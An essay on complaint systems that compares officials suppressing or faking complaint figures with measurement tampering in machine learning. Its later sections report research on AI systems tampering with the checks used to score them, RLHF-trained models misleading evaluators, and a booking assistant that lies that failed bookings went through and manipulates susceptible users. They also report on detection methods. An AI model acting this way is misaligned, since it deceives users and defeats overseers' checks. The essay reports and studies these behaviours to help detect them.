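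People give wrong answers for other reasons too. A resident may not have noticed that engineers came while she was at work. She may still be angry about the two years before they came, and the question may be her only chance to say so. Or she may want something that would harm somebody else. The township official with 600 cases a month said that settling one person's grievance often sets off complaints from others.

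A rule that no case can close without the complainant's consent also gives her a bargaining tool. Suppose the council has cleared her drain, and a street official's career depends on her agreeing that the case is resolved. She can refuse until she also gets a new fence. Few people would do this, but a small number of refusals could hurt the official's career, so giving in may be easier. Beijing residents have already learned to word their complaints so that the system treats them as urgent.

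Officials in Beijing call such cases "unreasonable requests". The category is too broad to be evidence of anything. It includes cases in which the complainant disputes that officials solved the problem, which are the cases complainant verification is meant to find. It also includes demands that conflict with city policy, such as objections to the demolition of illegal buildings, which were mostly migrants' homes. A street office can't reverse the demolition, but a family that has lost its home still has a grievance, and the people who made the policy should answer it.

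Every honest office will therefore have some cases that the complainant won't agree to close. If three in every 100 complainants dispute a sound repair or want something the office can't give, an honest office can report a resolution rate of at most 97 per cent. An office that reports 99 per cent has recorded some complaints as resolved when the complainant disagreed, or has persuaded some people to drop their objections. Superiors who demand more than 97 per cent are asking the office to do one or the other.

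### Repairs, and what they cost

Someone with nothing to gain from the answer should ask the complainant whether her complaint is resolved. In Beijing the city's hotline staff ring her, so the street or town office that handled the complaint doesn't mark its own work. But the city advertises its resolution rates, and the local office has usually spoken to the complainant first and recorded her saying that she is satisfied. She may not want to contradict herself to the next caller. An outside body could ring before the local office does, and ask whether anybody has suggested what she should say. Beijing already pays third parties to survey people about its yearly list of common problems. Outside calls would require money and give another organisation access to people's telephone numbers. The outside body may also have a stake in the answer if it wants its contract renewed, as the firms that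 ran China's air monitors did.

Random site visits can check the answers. If inspectors visited one in every 10,000 of Beijing's 24.2 million cases, they would make about 2,400 visits a year. If they found the problem solved in 95 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about one point either way, enough to check the city's headline figure. That is only about seven visits per street, far too few to rank the streets. Site visits also can't check complaints about late pensions or rude remarks, so inspectors would have to sample files and recordings for those. The inspectors must choose the cases themselves, after the office has closed them, or officials will fix the problems in the sample and leave the rest.

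Complainants can more safely say that a problem hasn't been fixed if the street office doesn't know who they are. The hotline can give the office a case number and the location of the problem, but withhold the complainant's name and telephone number. Engineers who need to get into a cellar would ask the hotline to arrange it. This slows down repairs and makes it awkward to ask simple questions, such as which of two drains the complainant means. It also can't hide who complained when only one household could have done so. That household's remaining protection is a law that punishes retaliation.

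Reopening cases deals with quick fixes that don't last. A repair that holds for a month will pass a callback on the eighth day but fail one on the sixtieth. The office should ask the complainant twice, the second time after the repair has been properly tested, for example by the next heavy rain, and reopen the original case if the problem has come back. If it opens a new case each time, it will record five successes for one drain that blocks five times. Under the State Council's guidance, hotlines should merge repeated complaints, which is sensible as long as the merged file keeps the number of calls. The drawback of late reopening is that officials can never be quite sure they have finished, and will sometimes have to answer for a new blockage unrelated to their work.

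When an engineer finds a drain clear and the complainant insists that it isn't, an appeal officer outside the department should look at the evidence and decide. The record should keep the engineer's finding, the complainant's account and the officer's ruling, because any one of them can be wrong. CPGRAMS lets citizens appeal only if they rate the outcome "poor", which spares satisfied people an extra step. But someone who politely rates an unsolved problem "average" can't appeal, so the form should include a separate question asking whether they want to.

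Appeals are slow and expensive, and articulate people are more likely to use them. An appeal officer with too many cases will start to side with the department by habit, because reading its file is quicker than inspecting the complainant's cellar. The share of appeals that succeed is only a rough check. A rate near zero could mean that the department's decisions are nearly always right or that the appeal officer isn't investigating. Somebody would have to inspect a few of the rejected complainants' drains to find out which.

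## Protecting dissent as a constraint on government rather than a cost

An appeal officer can inspect a drain only if somebody has complained about it. Callbacks and visits to closed cases also begin with a complaint, so an office can escape all these checks by frightening people into silence. The temptation to do this depends partly on how the office's superiors write its goal.

They can write it in two ways. One is to put a price on suppression and add it to the complaint count, which gives a score that officials try to keep low:

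score = complaints + penalty for suppression

When protecting dissent is a constraint, officials still try to reduce complaints, but they may use only actions that leave people free to complain. Suppression is prohibited, so there is no need to set a penalty for it and weigh that against its benefits.

### A price and a ban

Suppose a district receives 1,000 complaints a month and has enough staff for only one campaign to reduce them. Repairing drains would remove 300 complaints, while visiting persistent callers at home and mentioning that their permits are due for renewal would remove 500.

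| | Repair | Intimidation that removes 500 | Intimidation that removes 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints left | 700 | 500 | 400 |
| Score with a penalty of 150 | 700 | 650 | 550 |
| Score with a penalty of 250 | 700 | 750 | 650 |
| Under a constraint | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

With a penalty of 150, intimidation scores better than repair. A penalty of 250 makes repair the better choice, until word spreads and the visits remove 600 complaints instead of 500. The penalty works only if it exceeds the gap between the number of complaints intimidation removes and the number repair removes, and officials can widen that gap by getting better at intimidation. The constraint rules out intimidation however effective it becomes.

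The penalty must also allow for officials who don't get caught. If observers discover one campaign in four, a penalty of 250 averages about 62 per campaign, and the penalty would have to be more than 800 to cancel an advantage of 200. Officials who expect to escape detection can ignore a ban too. But an official who intimidates people when the penalty is 150 is doing what the goal rewards, an excuse that an official who breaks a ban doesn't have.

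However, a limit and a penalty often lead to the same solution. In convex problems, which are roughly those shaped like a single smooth bowl, a solution under some limit is also a solution under some penalty, and the reverse, according to *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011). The district's choice isn't convex, but a large enough penalty still works. Intimidation can remove at most 1,000 complaints, so any penalty above 700 makes repair the better choice.

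Somebody still has to know that the number is 700. If the district grows to 3,000 complaints and repairs still remove 300, it rises to 2,700. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, accept the equivalence for convex problems but say that people rarely know the right penalty in advance. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 or more. A finer search might well have found a penalty that worked, as they admit. But researchers can discard a bad model and start again, whereas a government learns that its penalty was too low when officials start threatening people.

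Ramirez and colleagues prefer methods that raise the penalty automatically for as long as the limit is broken. Suppose the district's penalty starts at 150 and rises by 100 after every month in which officials intimidate anyone. Officials gain from intimidation in the first month but not in the second, when the penalty is 250. Once intimidation can remove 600 complaints, they gain from it again for a month, until the penalty reaches 350. Each time, the penalty rises enough to remove the gain, but only after residents have endured another month of visits.

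A partial limit may have no right price. Suppose a council may leave up to 28 per cent of calls unanswered, and the first cuts to the telephone staff save little while closing the line saves its entire cost. Following an example in Ramirez and colleagues, let the line cost √(1 − u²), where u is the share of calls left unanswered. Answering every call then costs 1, answering none costs 0, and leaving 28 per cent unanswered costs 0.96. With a penalty of 0.9 × u, the totals are 1 for answering every call, 0.9 for answering none and about 1.21 for leaving 28 per cent unanswered. With a penalty of 1.1 × u, they are 1, 1.1 and about 1.27. A manager who chooses the lowest total will close the line in the first case and answer every call in the second, and no penalty proportional to u will make leaving 28 per cent unanswered the cheapest option.

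Who sets the penalty matters more in practice. Ramirez and colleagues observe that lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a constraint visibly changes the problem. A deputy mayor could cut a penalty from 250 to 150 in a spreadsheet that nobody outside the office reads. If a constraint barred officials from threatening callers, she would have to change a published rule to allow it. They advise using penalties for soft preferences and constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away, so we still need to show that free dissent is such a requirement.

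### Grounds for refusing to set a price

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuing a goal, rather than as goals to promote as far as possible. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate this with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. If the aim were to minimise innocent deaths, he should kill that person. A side constraint forbids this, so he must save the others another way if he can. Similarly, a mayor may not threaten one protester even to stop a rival faction from threatening ten.

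Nozick's reason was that people are separate individuals, each able to shape a life according to a plan, so nobody may use one person as a means to another's ends. Essential Scholars (2022) present this capacity as what the constraints protect. Critics accept that people are separate but doubt how much follows from it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Separateness is a reason to give rights great weight, but giving them unlimited weight needs another argument. Few councils would accept all of Nozick's conclusions anyway, since he thought that only a minimal state was legitimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains. Such a state would protect only life, liberty, property and contracts, so it would not clear drains.

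In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended a more generous state but ranked equal basic liberties, including political speech and assembly, above economic gains. He argued that people would choose this ranking if they didn't know what place in society they would occupy. Under it, no economic gain could make up for a lost liberty, so a government could not justify silencing a critic by clearing more drains. Rawls allowed limits on a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself, and he thought the ranking applied only once a society had reached reasonably favourable conditions.

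John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends dissent for what it contributes to knowledge. A suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, and even a false one, if people can voice it, keeps others from holding the truth out of mere habit. Mill wrote that our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". For example, a council has good grounds for believing its drains are clear only if people with wet cellars can contradict it.

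In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the political philosopher Philip Pettit compares citizens to authors when they vote and to editors when they challenge a decision through a court, an ombudsman or a protest. A newspaper editor controls the articles she rejects or changes. She also controls those she lets through, because writers anticipate her objections and she could have stopped publication. Pettit argues that people likewise keep their power "even when they are happy enough not to protest", provided that protest stays possible and has some chance of success. On this view, an observer can learn something from a quiet public only if people could have objected.

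Pettit adds three preconditions. People must broadly agree on which reasons count in public decisions, the government must disclose what it does and why, and people must trust the courts and tribunals to be impartial. He also cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who thought Victorian governments improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships because publicised abuses caused outrage and ministers feared seeming unresponsive. If his reading of the period is right, dissent produced redress even between elections.

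The argument from rights and the argument from evidence usually recommend the same rule, but sometimes they differ. If officials threaten one caller out of 400, the complaint count hardly changes and an auditor loses almost no evidence, yet the officials wrong that caller as much as if they had threatened everyone. If a council closes its hotline an hour earlier, it probably violates nobody's rights, but the auditor can no longer compare this year's count with last year's. If engineers inspected every drain, the auditor would no longer need complaints to find the blocked ones, but threatening the residents would still be wrong.

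The value of gathering evidence can normally be weighed against other uses of resources. An hour of hotline time might be worth less than another repair crew, and a penalty for losing evidence could reflect that. Intimidation is different because setting a penalty for it requires knowing how much of it there is, and it silences the people who could report it. This is a reason to ban intimidation even for those who doubt that rights are absolute.

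### What the rule should govern

A numerical constraint would backfire. If complaints were not allowed to fall, a district that reduced them by clearing 500 drains would break the rule, and staff could comply by phoning in complaints themselves or paying others to. A rule that the reporting rate must not fall is better, but a truthful explanation that a record storm caused the flooding would also lower the rate. Because estimates of the rate have wide margins of error too, an unexplained drop in it justifies investigating an office but isn't enough to convict it.

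The rule should instead govern how officials treat people who complain and the channels they use. Officials may not threaten people, punish them or withhold services from them for complaining, or make help conditional on silence. They also may not close, shorten or hide a channel, or delete or relabel complaints that come through it, unless an outside body has agreed beforehand. They may always make repairs, whatever happens to the number of complaints afterwards. Planted complaints, like those in Rajasthan, can check that the channels are open.

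Some laws already work this way. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law they learn of through their work. Member states must prohibit any retaliation against them, such as dismissal, demotion or a transfer of duties, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. The ban applies regardless of how many people the retaliation silenced.

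An employer's motive is hard to prove. Suppose 100 council workers report that colleagues are closing cases without visiting, and the council transfers ten of them within a year. If it normally transfers four in 100, about six of the transfers are probably retaliation, but nobody can tell which six. If each worker had to prove the council's motive, most of the six would lose. Under the directive, when a worker reports a breach and then suffers a detriment, the report is presumed to have caused it. JD Supra, a legal publisher, explains that whoever took the measure must then prove that it rested on "duly justified grounds". A council that planned the other four transfers before the reports should have documents showing this.

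That favours employers who keep good records, including those who start a file on every worker in case they need it. The directive also doesn't protect a resident who complains about her own drain, since she isn't reporting a breach discovered at work. She needs a similar presumption, for example if inspectors arrive to check her permits a week after her call. The harassment of New Yorkers who reported police officers' parking suggests that residents who complain do need protection.

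Gag clauses are easier to prove because someone has to write them down. Some American companies used standard contracts to threaten customers with lawsuits or charges for bad reviews. NADA's *Consumer Review Fairness Act*, a guide for car dealers, describes a horse-riding company that made customers promise not to call animal control or any government agency. The US *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* made such clauses in standard customer contracts void from the start. This comes closer to a constraint than a fine does, because a company can decide that a fine is worth paying but gets nothing from a clause that no court will enforce.

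A customer who doesn't know the law may still obey a void clause. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, can therefore take action whether or not a company carries out its threats. One proposed settlement would require the company LVTR to announce on its website for a year that its clause is void. The act excludes employment contracts. It also excludes terms that a customer had a real chance to negotiate, so it might not cover an individual settlement between an office and someone it has harmed.

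### The waivers at Porgera

Settlements are hardest to judge when they provide real redress but also close a channel for complaint. Security guards at the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea raped women from nearby communities over many years. The Canadian company Barrick Gold, which ran the mine from 2006 to 2015, set up a programme in 2012 to compensate them. *Righting Wrongs?* (Knuckey and Giannini, 2015), a study by human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard, reports that about 120 women accepted packages that included money, counselling, medical care and business training. In return, each signed away her right to sue the company.

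Eleven others, represented by the American organisation EarthRights International, refused, and Barrick offered them settlements that were reportedly about ten times as large. After an outcry, it paid the 120 another 30,000 kina each in 2015. Knuckey and Giannini put the extra amount each woman needed to match the eleven at 180,000 kina. Those figures imply original packages of about 20,000 kina, so even after the extra payment each woman had received roughly a quarter of what the eleven reportedly got. Outsiders can't check this because the settlements were confidential, and Barrick said the extra payment brought the two groups broadly into line.

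The programme's legal adviser worked in its office, and some women took her for the company's lawyer. One recalled being told that "Barrick is very giant like the mountain" and that she couldn't challenge it. Several wrongly believed that the waiver forbade them to discuss their package or criticise the company. This misunderstanding silenced people, and a lawyer who read only the waiver's text would have missed it.

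Barrick argued that a waiver was an appropriate way to bring finality to claims that women had agreed to settle. In *Allegations regarding the Porgera Joint Venture remedy framework* (2013), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) found no outright ban on waivers in international standards, but held that companies should avoid them "as far as possible", and that any waiver should be narrow and leave criminal cases open. By then Barrick had narrowed its waiver, which first barred women from taking part in "any legal action" against the company, to cover only civil claims related to the sexual violence. MiningWatch Canada, the campaign group that had raised the matter, welcomed the presumption against waivers but objected that "as far as possible" was ambiguous.

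People who have studied the programme disagree about whether the women got a fair deal. Enodo Rights' *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016) judged the remedies "equitable, even generous" under international law, and blamed faulty implementation and outside groups for leaving many women "disaffected, stigmatized and abused". Barrick Gold paid for that review, though Enodo describes its process as independent. Barrick also defended the programme, arguing that women could claim in confidence and without proof, which a court would not have allowed. Few of the women had a realistic chance of winning in a local court.

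None of this settles whether the money had to come with a waiver. Knuckey and Giannini suggest subtracting the package from any later award. If a woman received 20,000 kina and a court then awarded her 100,000, the company would owe her 80,000. That would prevent double payment, which was Barrick's stated reason for the waiver, but a company that can still be sued has less reason to set up a programme at all. The case for protecting a government office from later lawsuits is weaker, because lawsuits are one of the ways voters and legislators find out what it did.

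### Where protection stops

Some complaints are false. BSR's *In Search of Justice*, a later report that Barrick commissioned, notes that some claims at Porgera were true and others false. Under the Whistleblower Directive, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, people avoid liability if they had reasonable grounds to think that their report was necessary to reveal a breach. This protects honest mistakes but not deliberate lies. The accused office shouldn't decide whether a false report was a mistake or a lie, a point that the Chinese guidance on "malicious" callers leaves open.

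Abuse is a matter of how someone complains, so a council's response should restrict only that. If a caller reporting a blocked drain screams at a clerk, the council can end the call or ask the caller to write instead, but it can't refuse to record the blocked drain. One test is whether staff would treat a caller the same way for screaming abuse while praising the mayor.

A similar distinction applies to obstruction. Mill thought people should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Police can clear residents who block the depot gates and trap repair crews inside, but they shouldn't stop those residents from protesting across the road. This distinction is uncomfortable because people often turn to disruption after polite channels have failed. Pettit counts civil disobedience among the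 ways citizens keep a government in check. A court that punishes the blockade should at least ask what happened to the protesters' earlier complaints.

In an emergency, a council may have good reason to suspend part of its hotline. During a flood, for example, calls about overdue library books can keep operators from answering calls about people stranded on roofs. The suspension should have an end date, an outside body should approve any extension, and staff should store the suspended complaints and answer them later. Lines about the emergency itself should stay open, because governments make many of their worst mistakes in emergencies and complaints are especially useful then.

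Emergencies weaken the claim that no benefit can justify suppressing dissent. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who says they may is treating suppression as a very serious harm that can still be outweighed. Even then, the constraint determines who decides whether an emergency is severe enough. If a court or legislature decides this in public, the decision isn't left to the official who would benefit from the silence.

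Lawful persuasion is a bigger problem because the constraint permits it. A council must be free to argue with its critics, and banning that would suppress speech in order to protect it. But a chatbot that talked people out of 400 complaints, without threatening anyone or closing any channel, would satisfy the constraint and remove more complaints than the repair campaign, which removes only 300. The fault lies in the goal of reducing dissatisfaction. A council that had to minimise blocked drains instead, while leaving people free to complain, would gain nothing from the chatbot. If it has to keep dissatisfaction as its goal, it also needs a rule that no conversation may close a case while the drain is still blocked.

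The rule also misses suppression that is too slight to count as an act. If callers wait twelve minutes instead of eight, or the form gains another page, neither change looks like an attack on dissent. A limit such as "staff must answer nine calls in ten within ten minutes" catches some of this, but managers will tend to stay just inside it because it gives them no reason to do better. A penalty for each extra minute of waiting is a useful addition, since waiting time comes in degrees and a council can reasonably weigh it against other spending. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties for quantities that have no natural threshold.

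The rule also does not help residents who have stopped complaining because complaints achieve nothing. An office can obey the whole rule and still leave their drains blocked.

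## Measurement tampering in machine learning and what it shares with this problem

Developers often train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. The scores come from measurements such as software tests or users' ratings. In measurement tampering, the system makes those measurements look good without achieving the result they stand for, just as a government can earn good marks while a drain stays blocked. Researchers study this with test cases whose true result they know, so they can count how often a detector is wrong. An auditor of a government rarely has such cases and so can rarely make that count.

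### From crime figures to machine learning

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasted reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. People can reduce reported crimes by trial and error, because the figure soon shows which tactics work. A campaign can likewise test messages to find what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but such tests can't help Bob work out whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal, since it can search through far more tactics than people could try.

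Christiano described a future in which the police reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their own failures, "suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens". For a while people would notice each faulty measure and improve it, but in time the system would become too complicated for them to correct. He offered this as a scenario, without data, and said that none of his concerns were new. Washington's police valued stolen goods at $49 without the help of software, but whoever chose that price presumably knew why. A system that learns from complaint counts keeps any tactic that lowers them, so it could start discouraging callers without anyone deciding that it should.

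### A test with known answers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets that other researchers can use to test methods for detecting tampering. Each case consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and the true outcome, which the detector never sees during training. In the trusted cases, every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted cases are harder to understand, and some contain tampering, but no label shows which. The detector has to distinguish real positives, where every measurement looks good and the outcome is good, from fake positives, where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad.

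In the simplest collection, a short computer program starts with a diamond in a vault. One piece of code, the protector, is meant to keep it there, and another, the robber, is meant to take it. Three checks follow: how shiny the vault's shiniest object is, how hard its hardest object is, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has already added an equally hard rock and rewritten the code behind the other two checks, so all three give the same results as if the diamond were still there.

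The other collections use different material:

- **Generated stories.** GPT-4, a language model, wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. The measurements are what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the website.
- **Text properties.** A language model rewrites a passage under a list of conditional instructions, and the checks look for positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film. The question is whether one particular condition held, although other instructions can produce the same three features.
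- **Function correctness.** The question is whether a program is right, and the measurements are its tests. A function that should add two numbers but simply doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted cases are functions of four lines or fewer.

Most of the detection methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict them well, the model probably has to work out whether the diamond is still in the vault, so that information should exist somewhere among the numbers it computes. The researchers then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads those numbers. The methods differ in what they train it on:

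- **Evidence of tampering.** The probe learns to separate the trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. A contradiction suggests that somebody tried to tamper and failed, and a probe that recognises failed attempts may recognise successful ones too.
- **Dirtiness.** The probe learns to separate good-looking trusted cases from good-looking untrusted ones. The researchers then treat the cases least like the trusted ones as suspect. This works if fakes are stranger than genuine cases.
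- **Concept erasure.** The researchers first remove the information that every measurement looks good, and then train the probe on the trusted cases. If z is the list of numbers for a case, and n is the direction (of length 1) from the average case with a bad measurement to the average case with none, they replace z with z − (z · n)n. The probe then has to rely on something else, perhaps the diamond.

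Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the diamonds, saying in one place that no method came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes and in another that four did. On the text properties, probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines but scored far below the probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, none of the new methods beat the simplest baselines.

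A detector that scores 0.95 still makes many mistakes. In the untrusted diamond cases used for training, one in five of those that looked good was fake, so 1,000 good-looking cases would include 200 fakes. If the scores of real and fake cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 190 of the fakes also flags about 200 of the 800 real cases. An observer who treated each flag as proof would accuse honest offices slightly more often than dishonest ones.

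In the two collections with poor results, an honest programmer's mistake can easily make a function pass some tests and fail others, so a contradiction between measurements is weak evidence of tampering. In the diamond and story collections, measurements rarely contradict each other unless somebody has tampered. Roger and colleagues think the honest contradictions make the two function collections less realistic. For complaints they may make them more realistic, because a slow repair or a rude clerk can also put a satisfied neighbour and an angry one in the same file.

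The trusted cases can also mislead. On the stories, a probe trained only on them scored well below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank fakes above genuine cases. An auditor who learns what a genuine repair looks like from easy, well-inspected complaints could make the same mistake with hard ones. The diamond test also left out cases where the diamond was safe but at least one check would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. It therefore didn't test for the equivalent of a council that clears a drain and also coaches the resident in what to say.

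### A later attempt

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the diamonds and stories with a method that doesn't use the measurements on untrusted cases. It trains two classifiers to answer correctly on the trusted cases and to disagree more firmly on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. One classifier may then learn "the diamond is safe" and the other "the measurements look good", which always go together in the trusted cases.

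The new method came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories, but probing for evidence of tampering still did best on both, scoring 0.985 and 0.961 in this rerun. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector that scores 0.985 would catch the same 190 fakes and flag only about 60 real cases. But the probe was the same one used in 2023. Daniels and colleagues suspect that its higher scores come from chance differences in training and warn against comparing them with the old ones. They did not test the text properties or function correctness, where the earlier probes had done worst.

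The method could suit an office that never leaves a failed attempt behind. But its user must first set a minimum for how often the two ideas give different answers, and the method works badly if that minimum is too high. An auditor would therefore need a rough idea of how common fake closures are before looking for them.

### Systems trained on people's approval

The researchers in these experiments planted the tampering themselves instead of training a system to tamper. Other studies have examined what systems learn when their scores depend on human approval. Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high ratings from the second.

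Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with human feedback makes its wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent after. For wrong programs, the rate rose by 18 points.

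The trained models picked out or made up supporting evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and training had rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story task. The code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of examples the model could not have known the answer. The second model, which supplied the rewards, never saw the story. When the researchers gave both models the full stories and used a newer model prompted to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. With the stories cut again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did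 not return, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but their result suggests that models act on it when they can't find the answer. A model that could find the answer learned to give it, while one that couldn't read the story could raise its score only by arguing well, much as the Lakeville bureau could only soothe callers because it couldn't close a factory.

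In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they rated the model badly if it reported the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. An office that closes a drain complaint without a visit is in the same position if the resident can't see the drain.

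The researchers then tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect and still lets it avoid admitting the error. Adding standard safety training did little to reduce harmful advice in a therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests.

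A model can learn to manipulate users even when only some of them are easy to influence. In the therapy setting, the researchers made 2 per cent of the simulated users give good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on public tests for flattery and abusive language did not change. If an office's chatbot did the same and 2 per cent of its callers were susceptible, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible caller. An auditor who saw two would probably take them for isolated lapses.

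All of these users were simulated, and many of the descriptions called the susceptible ones gullible, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. Real complainants would be harder to sort. But an auditor could copy one of the researchers' checks, in which they gave the model two users who differed only in character and compared the replies. The auditor could send an office's chatbot complaints about the same blocked drain from two invented people, one confident and one eager to be told what to think.

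### Rewarding only the intended effect

If a reward encourages tampering, developers can try to change the reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed marking some parts of the world, such as people's opinions, as delicate and rewarding a system only for effects that don't pass through them.

The programme that cleared 200 of 1,000 drains also halved people's willingness to complain, and complaints fell from 180 to 72. An ordinary reward would credit the programme with the whole drop of 108. A path-specific reward would credit it with only 36, because there would have been 144 complaints if people had stayed as willing to complain as before. A programme that only frightened people out of complaining would get no credit under this reward.

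Calculating that reward requires an estimate of what the reporting rate would have been without the programme, and an office that supplied this estimate could tamper with it. The reward also removes only the motive for discouraging reports, so an office could still discourage them by accident. Some good effects come from changing people's minds. The clerk who truthfully showed a pensioner that her payment had moved by a week did her job that way, but this rule would give the clerk no credit.

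Carroll and colleagues have studied systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposed estimating how a recommender would shift users' tastes before deployment, and penalising shifts outside a range that its designers consider safe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each definition either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

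A complaint office faces the same choice between a resident's earlier and later opinions. She may want her drain cleared, then decide after a sympathetic call that flooding is normal. Using her later opinion rewards the office for the call, but using her earlier one gives it no credit when a call corrects a mistaken opinion. Williams and colleagues doubt that any of these proposals is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

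### Matching the terms

The parts of the diamond test correspond fairly closely to those of a complaint system:

| Term | Complaint system | Diamond test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Whether the drain is clear | Whether the diamond is in the vault | An insult leaves nothing to inspect |
| Indicators | Complaint count, closure, callback answer | Shine, hardness, printed description | Residents supply some indicators and may refuse |
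| Tampering | Coaching the resident or closing the case early | Adding a hard rock or rewriting a check | Some ways of calming people are legitimate |
| Trusted cases | Drains that an independent engineer has inspected | Programs built only from simple actions | Inspections cost money and can be out of date within days |

An auditor could therefore adapt the best of the 2023 methods:

1. Independent engineers inspect a random sample of closed cases without warning. Those where the record proves accurate become the trusted cases.
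2. The auditor collects cases with contradictory indicators, for example where the resident said she was satisfied but two neighbours rang about the same drain the next day.
3. A classifier learns how the two groups differ, perhaps in how quickly officials closed the case or how they worded the closing note.
4. The classifier scores the cases where every indicator looks good, and engineers visit the most suspicious ones.

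Such a detector could be useful even if it made too many mistakes to justify accusing anyone. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 good-looking cases are fake and engineers can visit 100. Random visits would find about 20 fakes. On the same bell-curve assumption, visits guided by a detector that scores 0.95 would find about 94, and visits guided by a poor one that scores 0.7 would find about 45. Engineers should still make some random visits, because otherwise nobody would find the kinds of fake that the detector misses.

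### When every measure agrees

Several good figures from one office are less reassuring than they look. Let p be the chance that an ordinary error makes any one indicator look good although nobody fixed the problem. Let c be the chance that a single cause, such as one manager, makes all of them look good together. With k indicators, the chance that all of them are wrong is

c + (1 − c) × pᵏ

If p is 20 per cent and c is zero, three indicators all mislead in 0.8 per cent of unrepaired districts, and six almost never do. If c is 5 per cent, three mislead in about 5.8 per cent of them and six in about 5.0 per cent. Adding indicators can't bring the rate below c. Even if every repaired district had perfect figures, such figures would favour repair by a likelihood ratio of at most 20. To do better, an observer needs an indicator that the manager can't influence.

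Indicators can also fail together because one contains another. Fisman and colleagues, for example, rejected satellite estimates that contained the official ground readings. An office could create a similar problem by using one language model to answer complainants, summarise their replies and rate how satisfied they sounded, since a misinterpretation by the model would affect all three results.

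Training makes agreement between measurements even less informative. A system that tampers with two measurements out of three gets a poor score, so training discourages partial tampering but not complete tampering. Roger and colleagues point out that their best method would then lack the contradictions it learns from. They suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper where it can do little harm.

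A detector trained on staged examples may fail on real ones, though. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had detected faults almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, when researchers deliberately trained a model to produce them. It did no better than guessing on misleading answers that arose from ordinary training. The flaws in their set-up may have affected this result too. Still, an auditor who trains a detector on invented closing notes should test it on real ones that engineers have checked.

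### Where the comparison breaks
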